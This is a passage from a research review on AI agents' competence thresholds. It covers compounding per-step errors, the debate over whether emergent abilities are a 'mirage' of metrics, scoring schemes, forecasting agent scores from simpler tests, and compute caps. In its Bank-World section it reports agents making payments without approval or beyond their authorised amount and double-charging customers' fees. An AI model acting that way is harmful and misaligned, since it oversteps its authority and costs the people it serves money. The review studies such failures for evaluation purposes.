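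Progress over time can also make the rise seem sudden. Going from 10% to 90% success on a fixed task takes a 22-fold fall in the error rate, or about 4.5 halvings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported, this takes about 16 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 31. Both figures assume a constant hazard rate. If the hazard falls during a task, the rise takes longer. Someone who tries agents on the same job every 18 months could reasonably conclude that agents had suddenly started to work.

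Growth in compute alone would not have produced such a quick change. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 900-fold increase takes four to five years. They also estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. Together, these shorten the time to about two and a half years, which fits the older pace but not the recent one. Part of the difference may come from training models specifically to act as agents, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had predicted would make horizons grow faster.

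### Predicting agents' scores from simpler tests

A smooth curve should be predictable, at least once enough of it is visible. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. To get predictions this close, they left out runs that scored less than five points above random guessing. They also report that the fits become unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also notes that a law predicting accuracy directly from compute works when models already perform above chance.

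This rules out the method for agents that still score near zero on long tasks. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues developed an alternative that predicts these agents' scores from tests on which weak models already do well. They gathered standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and found that three weighted averages of the results accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability score, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, but the researchers could still place all the models on one scale and fit an S-shaped curve relating ability to success on harder tasks.

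They then applied the method to agents, using overall scores on AgentBench and on AgentBoard, a similar collection of tasks. They held out the best-performing tenth of the models, fitted the curve to the rest, and accurately predicted the held-out models' scores. Programming skill carried a large weight in both predictions. These results are evidence against the idea that acting as an agent is a separate ability that can't be predicted from weak models' other scores. But the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, so the test consisted of three predictions. Overall scores also average over many kinds of task, so the method could predict them well but still be inaccurate on some tasks, such as the household tasks on which GPT-4 was so far ahead.

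Ruan and colleagues had better evidence for tasks without agents. They took four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and found smooth curves once they plotted dozens of models. They could often locate the steep part of the curve using only models that scored slightly above chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. Predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because the same compute produces different amounts of ability in different model families.

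In a 2025 follow-up, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues hid the later results of 38 models and tested how well six such methods predicted the best scores of each period from past data alone. Predicting a general ability score from release date, and then the benchmark score from that, gave a typical error of 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for predicting the benchmark score directly from compute. Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, had found that direct predictions from compute were more accurate than those that used an intermediate measure. The results probably differ because Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, which made compute a good measure of progress, whereas the 38 models came from many developers. The backtest covered question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, not agents, and some test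 periods were only about two months long.

When Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 in well-tuned scaffolds and in January 2028 in the simple one. Predicting when a model will cross a competence floor therefore also requires predicting what scaffold engineers will build around it.

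More recent work has kept the basic idea. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that scaling laws based on benchmark scores predict better than those based on compute or model size. *PACE* (2026) proposes using individual questions from cheap benchmarks in place of expensive agent tests. It argues that a benchmark like SWE-bench draws on planning, coding and checking, which simpler tests already measure.

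### What a compute cap would do

Under this model, a cap on training compute limits the length of tasks that agents can do but does not stop them from acting as agents. In the first table, a cap at 100 units of compute keeps the per-step error rate from falling below 1%. Agents trained at the cap would still complete 10-step tasks 90% of the time and 69-step tasks half the time, but they would almost never complete 1,000-step tasks unless something corrected their errors.

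The cap would also be a crude way to control task length. With an exponent b of 0.454, lowering the cap tenfold shortens the feasible task by a factor of only 2.8, and shortening the task tenfold requires lowering the cap about 160-fold. A regulator who was unsure whether b was 0.25 or 0.5 would be unsure whether to lower the cap 10,000-fold or 100-fold to shorten the task tenfold.

The horizon allowed under a regulator's fixed compute cap would also grow as algorithms improved. If better algorithms are worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, the horizon doubles about every 15 months. Whitfill and colleagues give a very wide 95% interval for algorithmic progress, from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. The horizon would double every 27 months at the low end and every five months at the high end. Scaffolds raise the horizon further. On the model's assumptions, the improvement from 33%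 to 62% on SWE-bench Verified is equivalent to using about six times the training compute, and developers could make it without a new training run.

The effect of a compute cap depends on which compute it covers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments that also need compute. A cap on the size of single training runs would not affect most of these experiments. A cap on developers' total research compute would slow algorithmic progress as well, and in their model, halving the growth of total compute halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows towards the end of the decade, they calculated that agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates are based on extending a trend that ended in 2025, and on the assumption that compute, not research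 labour, limits progress. If AI systems could find better algorithms without many more experiments, horizons could keep growing even under a cap on total compute.

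## Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. Before agents were common, researchers were already debating how often this happens, mostly in tests where a language model answers a single question.

### The 2022 definition and its warning

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As training compute increases, performance stays close to random guessing up to some unpredictable scale, then rises well above chance. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

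The same paper contains the main objection to its own thesis. The exact string match metric gives credit only if the output is identical to the right answer, so when answers are long it "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence." The same could happen with multi-step problems when graders look only at the final answer. This objection applies the product rule to text. Wei and colleagues considered it an incomplete explanation at best, because it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance, and because they had also found jumps on classification tasks, where a model picks one option and nothing compounds.

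Their appendix has evidence for both sides. On six tasks, they measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss fell with model size even among the smaller models, whose scores stayed flat, so those models were making improvements that didn't show in their scores. But when they rescored three text-writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit, the jumps remained.

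### The tests behind the "mirage" claim

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the warning into predictions. In their model, the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with model size, and accuracy on an answer of L tokens is p^L. Their alternative score, token edit distance, is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, roughly L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases accuracy from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

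The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", and in the appendix that the error rate per token is not constant either. They kept the model because its curves resemble the published ones. This resemblance shows that smooth improvement could have produced the reported jumps, but doesn't prove that it did.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested the four GPT-3 models then available, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the same answers improved gradually when scored by edit distance. Only the scoring had changed, so this is good evidence that the metric shapes the curve. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because four widely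 spaced model sizes can't rule out a jump between two of them. The jump that Wei and colleagues had reported at 13 billion parameters falls between the two largest models, which had 6.7 billion and 175 billion.

The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance. The ability was rare in small models but not absent, so it did not meet the 2022 definition on these tasks. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that this result is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look gentle. They are right that the rise is still large, but a large rise from a low accuracy is easier to anticipate than one from zero, provided that someone has run enough tests to detect the low accuracy.

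Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. Compounding predicts both patterns. But Berti and colleagues note that the comparison with the mathematical model is only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. Answers of at most five digits are too short to distinguish the compounding formula, p^n, from rivals such as Raju and Netrapalli's account of accumulating errors.

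Compounding also explains less when answers are short. Berti and colleagues cite earlier results on three-digit addition, in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, these figures correspond to per-digit reliabilities of about 22%, 43% and 93%, so the single step itself improved greatly. In AgentBench's household tasks, by contrast, a difference of about four percentage points per step would separate 16% success from 78%. Compounding therefore explains agents' scores better than it explains the arithmetic results that began the dispute.

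### Rescoring published results

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if a jump were a property of a model and a task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They looked for jumps using an emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical gap between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, two of which accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

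Those two metrics were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise. Errors don't compound across steps in a multiple-choice question, but the score has a cutoff. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. This partly answers the point about classification tasks, since a cutoff can also turn a smooth improvement into a jump.

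Berti and colleagues argue that the analysis set the threshold for emergence too high, at a score of 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5. The 92% figure comes from Wei's labels, so it does not depend on that threshold, but it has a different weakness. If most tasks use the same two metrics, those metrics will account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias, where nobody would expect a new ability to appear. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some jumps were chance findings. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give some 88,000 combinations, and a few of them would probably look like jumps by chance.

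A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. The researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer. The jumps disappeared. This supports a cutoff effect, but the data are limited, since Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, one of which had originally shown no jump.

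Finally, the researchers created jumps in image models, where no one had reported any. They trained a series of networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at recognising single handwritten characters but seemed to jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly. This last test resembles an agent's task, since one mistake spoils the whole sequence. These results show that harsh scoring is enough to produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

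The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have real ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that claim, because they rescored existing models and did not predict a large model's results from those of smaller ones.

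### A smooth score may still be hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later study that shares all three authors with the mirage paper, separates smoothness from predictability. It tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the score reflected only how the model divided its probability among the listed options. The share was no higher for the Brier score, and it was lower for accuracy.

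Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, which fluctuates as models grow. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over the wrong options, but incorrectly if all of it goes to one of them. Agents probably have the same problem when they choose among permitted actions. A model can give the right action a higher probability than before and still pick a wrong one, if the probability of that one has risen faster.

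Wei's main condition for taking smooth substitute metrics seriously was that they predict the harsh ones. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written after the mirage paper, he said that finding such a metric would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. Ruan and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues have since made such predictions, with the best results where some of the models already score above chance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the abilities are still unpredictable because the mirage paper does not explain which metrics will show a jump, or when.

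### Whether only the right answer counts

Wei also replied that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine presents the opposite intuition, that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

Edit distance does not capture that intuition either. Berti and colleagues point out that a model answering 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. An answer of 9723 has the same edit distance but is off by one. A model could also improve its edit distance just by learning that sums of this kind usually have four digits, without getting better at addition. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill. The mirage argument uses it more narrowly, to check whether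 single tokens improve gradually while whole answers seem to jump, and it suits that purpose better.

Other critics doubt that changing the metric removes every jump. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. Wei gives the example of transliterating into the phonetic alphabet, where cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. Berti and colleagues cite further cases, including work by Du and colleagues in which jumps on knowledge tests remained under the Brier score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all. If per-step reliability can also jump, a threshold for agents could reflect both that jump and the need to get many steps right.

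The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the argument about metrics but denies that it makes every jump a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, resemble the hurdle because every step has to succeed.

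Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into simple, predictable parts until someone has solved it. In such cases, we still couldn't tell from an exact forecast of a model's loss which new tasks the model could do. This is a serious problem for forecasting agents' abilities from per-step reliability. The steps in arithmetic are the digits of the answer, but when no agent has completed a task, people may not know which steps it needs, how many there are or which are hard.

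### One 40-step task, scored four ways

The same dispute arises whenever someone scores an agent. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The table shows four ways to score the same runs.

| Per-step reliability | Share of steps correct | Share completed before the first error | Half the credit held back until the task is complete | Tasks fully completed |
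|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 22% | 46% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 41% | 54% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 82% | 83% | 67% |

The best agent gets a slightly larger share of steps right than the worst, but completes about 45 times as many tasks. Both columns describe the same behaviour, and under these assumptions one can calculate either column from the other.

Published benchmarks use versions of all four. *ClawForge* (2026) reports both a partial-credit score and a strict score for each workflow. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) automatically fails an item if something it depends on has failed. When every step in a task depends on the one before, progress therefore ends at the first error, as in the middle column of figures. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) awards half the credit in proportion to progress and the other half only if the task is finished. *AutomationBench* (2026)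 gives no partial credit, but it checks only the final state of the software, so an agent that repairs a mistake can still get full marks.

Partial credit preserves information that the strict score discards. In the 40-step example, about four in five failed runs at 99% reliability contain a single wrong step, compared with about one in fifteen at 90%. A person could rescue many of the 99% agent's failed runs by finding and fixing one mistake. Partial credit can also separate weak agents with the same strict score. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Mac computers, two versions of the model UI-TARS each completed two of 140 tasks that involve several applications (1.4%). Their partial scores were 12.9% for the larger version and 8.9% for the smaller.

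Partial scores need a baseline, however, because a positive score does not prove that an agent has some of the skill a task requires. Some checks in *MacAgentBench* test whether the agent left other files undamaged, and an agent can pass these by doing nothing useful. For this reason, one combination of model and scaffold got a small partial score without completing any tasks.

Real failures also cluster more than the 40-step example assumes. In the same test, GPT-5.4 completed 48.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 64.1%. If it had passed each check independently with probability 64.1%, it would have completed only 41% of tasks with two checks and 11% of tasks with five. Its failures must have fallen mostly on certain tasks, which kept the strict score well above p^n.

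The result also depends on what counts as a whole task. *FilingLoop* (2026) tests agents on reviewing and revising companies' disclosure documents. Two versions of its own agent reached the end of 379 out of 380 tasks, but their work failed one or more requirements in at least 360 of those. The version that met the most requirements fully completed 19 tasks, one fewer than a rival agent. When each company's entire review was scored as one unit, that version passed two companies and the rival passed none. These numbers are too small to rank the agents, but scores can fall very low when the scoring unit grows from one requirement to a company's whole review.

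### When part of a task has value

Which score matters to a user depends on how useful unfinished work is. A half-written report can save the user hours if the finished half is sound and the gaps are obvious. The value of such a report grows roughly with the share completed, so a steady rise in partial credit reflects a steady rise in usefulness.

But documents do not always work this way. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 tasks that required researching a subject on the web and producing a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of them, although its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%. Those partial scores overstate how useful the results were, because mistakes in visual steps often made a document unusable even when the agent had done more than half of the other steps correctly.

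The strict score, which requires an agent to pass every check, probably understates how useful the agent's work is. One task asks for a slide deck on the history of video games for a class of 12- and 13-year-olds. It has 22 checks, including whether the headings are in bold italics. An agent that passed each check 97% of the time, independently, would pass all 22 only about half the time, but a teacher could easily use many of the decks that failed.

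Grading errors also compound. An expert agreed with the automatic grader on 82 of 100 sampled checks. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of correct steps, a flawless deck with 22 checks would get full marks only about a third of the time. Gill and colleagues corrected each grading program until it passed a model answer, which should make such errors rarer on good work. Still, grading errors may account for some of the apparent floor in scores on a long all-or-nothing test.

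Payments are a clearer case for strict scoring. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. They completed 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. On single-turn tasks, where the user sends only one instruction, the models made the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out all the required actions in 173 of those.

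Some of the failed attempts did harm. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. In 23 of these, the customer ended up $344.20 short. Each action looks reasonable by itself, so a score that judged actions one at a time might pass both and overstate per-step reliability.

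In 41 of 255 attempts on nine other tasks, agents made payments without approval or for the wrong amount. One transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. A partial-credit metric becomes almost all-or-nothing when a single serious mistake cancels the value of everything else. *Bank-World* gives partial credit but sets the score to zero if the agent breaks a mandatory requirement. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in 84 of 200 single-turn attempts, partial marks in 4, and zero in 112.

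Half-finished work can also be worse than none. If an agent stops midway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, staff may find some records in the old system, some in the new one and some in both. Scoring that migration at 50% would be misleading, because the company would have been better off if the agent had never started.

A jump in scores is therefore an artifact when the test is stricter than the user needs, as with the bold italic headings, or when it has too few questions to detect rare successes. When the user needs the entire task done, the jump is a real consequence of the task, and replacing the metric would only hide it. Neither case requires a sudden change inside the model. The philosopher Havlík (2025) adds in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that changing the metric does not alter the fact that a model has gained an ability, which is true but leaves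 open whether the model gained it suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric depends on human preferences, and knew of no study that had measured whether people's judgements have sharp cutoffs.

Losses from failed attempts can produce a cutoff even when everyone agrees on the measurements. If a completed task gains 1 and a failed attempt loses h, an agent that succeeds with probability S gains S − h(1 − S) per attempt on average. This is positive only when S is greater than h/(1 + h). If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the agent must succeed more than half the time, which requires a per-step reliability of at least 98.3% on the 40-step task. An agent at 98% would lose 0.11 per attempt on average, while one at 99% would gain 0.34, so one percentage point determines whether the agent is worth using. If a failure loses nine times what a success gains, the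 required reliability rises to 99.7%.

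## Whether the reliability of single steps itself jumps

Compounding can explain a competence threshold only if per-step reliability rises smoothly as models improve. The rival explanation is that a required skill appears abruptly. Suppose a model does 49 steps of a 50-step task with 99.9% reliability but never completes the task because it lacks a skill that the remaining step requires. If its successor has the skill and gets that step right 90% of the time, the success rate jumps from zero to 86%, even with no improvement on the other 49 steps.

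With this change, average per-step reliability rises only from 97.9% to 99.7%, which looks like the small, smooth gain that the compounding account relies on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to score each kind of step separately, counting only the runs that reached it. They also need a continuous measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the right action, and models close enough in ability to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. Most of the evidence comes from question-answering tests and small models trained for the purpose, so it bears on agents only indirectly.

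### A Korean test where only the last step breaks the trend

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) introduces a test called HRMCR, in which a program writes each question and its step-by-step solution. In the Date questions, a model must identify a Korean holiday, work out a birthday from a phrase such as "the day before yesterday", add some days and convert the result to the lunar calendar. In the Zodiac questions, it must infer people's ages from clues such as how politely they address each other, then name a zodiac animal. Each kind has 50 questions, with five steps for Date and up to seven for Zodiac. GPT-4o graded the answers of 20 models and marked the first wrong step in each.

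The final scores of 19 models stay near zero and then climb as training compute increases. The best EXAONE model averaged 1%, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B 12%, and OpenAI's o1 45%. Son and colleagues then left out the top five models and fitted a straight line to the others' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the top five's accuracy at every step except the last. The last Zodiac step is a simple division, which nobody considers an emergent ability, so they suggested that the jump came from errors accumulating over the steps. They expected that if the tasks were split into smaller steps, accuracy would follow a straight line at every step.

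That conclusion does not follow. Because the grader marked the first error, the accuracy at each step is the share of answers with no mistake up to that point, so it already includes accumulated errors. If accumulation caused the jump, the predictions should have become gradually worse over the intermediate steps. The reliability of the last step alone is the number of answers still correct after it divided by the number correct before it. The table gives this figure for the Date questions, where the last step is the conversion to the lunar calendar.

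| Model | Correct before the conversion (of 50) | Correct after it | Reliability of the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| o1-mini | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| o1 | 30 | 17 | 57% |

The last four models made the conversion correctly in 64 of 94 cases (68%), compared with 13 of 135 (10%) for the other 16 models in the test. GPT-4o mini reached the conversion almost as often as GPT-4o but usually got it wrong. On these questions, the models differ mainly in this one step, perhaps because the weaker ones haven't learned the lunar calendar well enough.

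On the Zodiac questions, reliability on the last step rose more gradually. Qwen2.5 models got that step right in 0 of 5 cases at 7 billion parameters, 6 of 14 at 14 billion, 8 of 14 at 32 billion and 10 of 14 at 72 billion. GPT-4o and o1 got it right every time they reached it.

These counts are small, and the grader did not always locate errors correctly. In a published example, o1 made a mistake in the second step by treating New Year's Day as a lunar date, but the grader recorded the first failure two steps later. Grading mistakes like this could make a late step look harder than it is, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 10% and 68%.

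### Success rates too small for ordinary tests

An apparent jump from zero may start from a success rate too low for the test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a method called PassUntil, which lets a model attempt each question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts on most tasks. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, so a first success on attempt 20,000 gives an estimate of one in 20,000.

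The researchers trained two series of seven models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. On three tasks, the rise followed the same formula as the compounding model, S = exp(−cN^(−α)), with model size N in place of training compute. One of the three, guessing films from emoji, was a standard example of an emergent ability.

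They used only the six smaller models of the first series to predict that the largest would succeed in 5.987% of attempts at a set of programming problems, and the true figure was 5.990%. The precision was partly luck, since the same method's predictions for a larger model were off by about 3% on the second series and by 19% on the film task.

Other tasks broke the formula. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

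ln(−ln S) = ln c − α ln N

Under the product rule, −ln S is roughly the expected number of errors per attempt, so a straight line means that each doubling of model size divides the errors by the same factor. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unnatural pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five tasks the line bent downwards, meaning that each doubling cut errors by a larger factor than the one before, which they called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the line is unclear.

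Compounding can't produce this acceleration if every step follows the formula, so where errors fall ever faster, at least some steps must depart from it. Hu and colleagues prove that combining steps with different exponents bends the line the other way, because the errors from fast-improving steps soon become negligible while those from slow-improving steps remain. For example, suppose a run initially has ten errors from steps with an exponent of 1 and ten from steps with an exponent of 0.25. The first tenfold increase in size divides the total by 3.0, the next by 2.0 and the one after by 1.8.

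The researchers favor the explanation that a model contains several internal mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task, and that its success depends on the best one. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over, and errors then fall more quickly. A formula with two circuits fitted the results better than the original formula, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models, so it would probably have fitted better even if the explanation were wrong.

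Hu and colleagues describe their check of this hypothesis as superficial. They acknowledge that they fitted the accelerating curves but did not predict them, that they trained no model larger than 2.4 billion parameters, and that their method works only where random guessing almost never succeeds. Accelerated emergence is still a smooth rise, not a jump. For an agent, it would mean that a forecast based on small models puts the threshold too high, and that success rises from 10% to 90% over a narrower range of compute than a constant exponent implies.

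### A threshold in pretraining loss

Repeated sampling can't settle whether reliability jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss, whatever their size, did about equally well on twelve sets of questions.

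Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve sets. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

Harsh scoring doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because the probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat up to the same point. A shortage of questions doesn't explain it either, since with 14,042 questions, chance moves a guesser's score by only about 0.4 percentage points. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only on the two sets of exam questions. GSM8K problems take several steps and earn credit only for the right final answer, so compounding could explain the flat stretch there.

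The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 would therefore show knowledge.

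This objection could also undermine the best-known evidence for the mirage claim, the rescoring in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks, so the smaller models' smooth improvement may have come from spreading probability more evenly across the options. The general point about the Brier score is sound, but applying it to LaMDA depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided their scores by the number of options.

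Du and colleagues found that scores start to rise once the loss falls below 2.2, but the rise is gradual rather than a jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They don't know why four different tests share a threshold, but they suspect that difficulty matters more than format. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start.

### Sudden learning during training

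Experiments with artificial languages can show what a model learns at the moment its scores jump. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues invented such a language for *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025). It has a simple grammar, and its 900 things and 18,000 properties are divided into ten classes. Its rules allow a sentence in which a man walks, but not one in which a telephone walks. The researchers trained a small model to write sentences in this language, unscramble them and build them from given words.

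The model learned the grammar within about 100 rounds of training. At around 1,000 rounds, its ability to match verbs with suitable subjects and objects suddenly rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect. Scores for unscrambling jumped soon afterwards. The share of single words in the right place jumped too, although this metric gives partial credit and should have smoothed out a jump caused by scoring alone. Much later, the model started to learn which descriptions fit which things, including pairs it had never seen together.

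The researchers explain this last stage with percolation theory, which describes how scattered connections join up. In their account, each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots when they appear in the same sentence in the model's training data. At first the lines form many small clusters. When the number of lines reaches roughly the square root of the number of things times the number of properties, the clusters merge into one large network. The model can then infer that a lawyer walks, because lawyers share other properties with people who walk in the training data.

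On this account, quadrupling the number of properties should delay the change by a factor of two, and the delays in the experiment matched that prediction. The model's ability to unscramble descriptive sentences was delayed much more, by a factor that would be eight for the same increase, and Lubana and colleagues had no explanation for this. Their results concern the amount of training data, not the size of the model, but they show that an abrupt change can still happen at a predictable point.

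Similar jumps occur in models trained on ordinary text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each started from different random settings. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. According to the accompanying essay, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the probability one 410-million-parameter model assigned to the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose sharply to about 0.6. This probability is a continuous measure of a single step, so neither a scoring cutoff nor compounding can explain the jump.

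At the same moment, the model learned where to direct its attention, for example to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the list. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck. The saved versions are 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. But the tasks were simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn more sophisticated skills in this way.

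Some of these jumps may be predictable from changes inside the model. In small models trained on simple algorithms, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that attention gradually approached the right pattern before performance suddenly improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that internal and visible changes may not happen together or be equally abrupt. Model size is a less certain predictor. Larger Pythia models learned the tasks earlier on average, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the timing of induction heads, a closely related mechanism that lets models continue repeated sequences, did not depend on model size.

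### Differences between training runs

Developers usually train a large model only once, so nobody sees how it would have turned out with a different random seed. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

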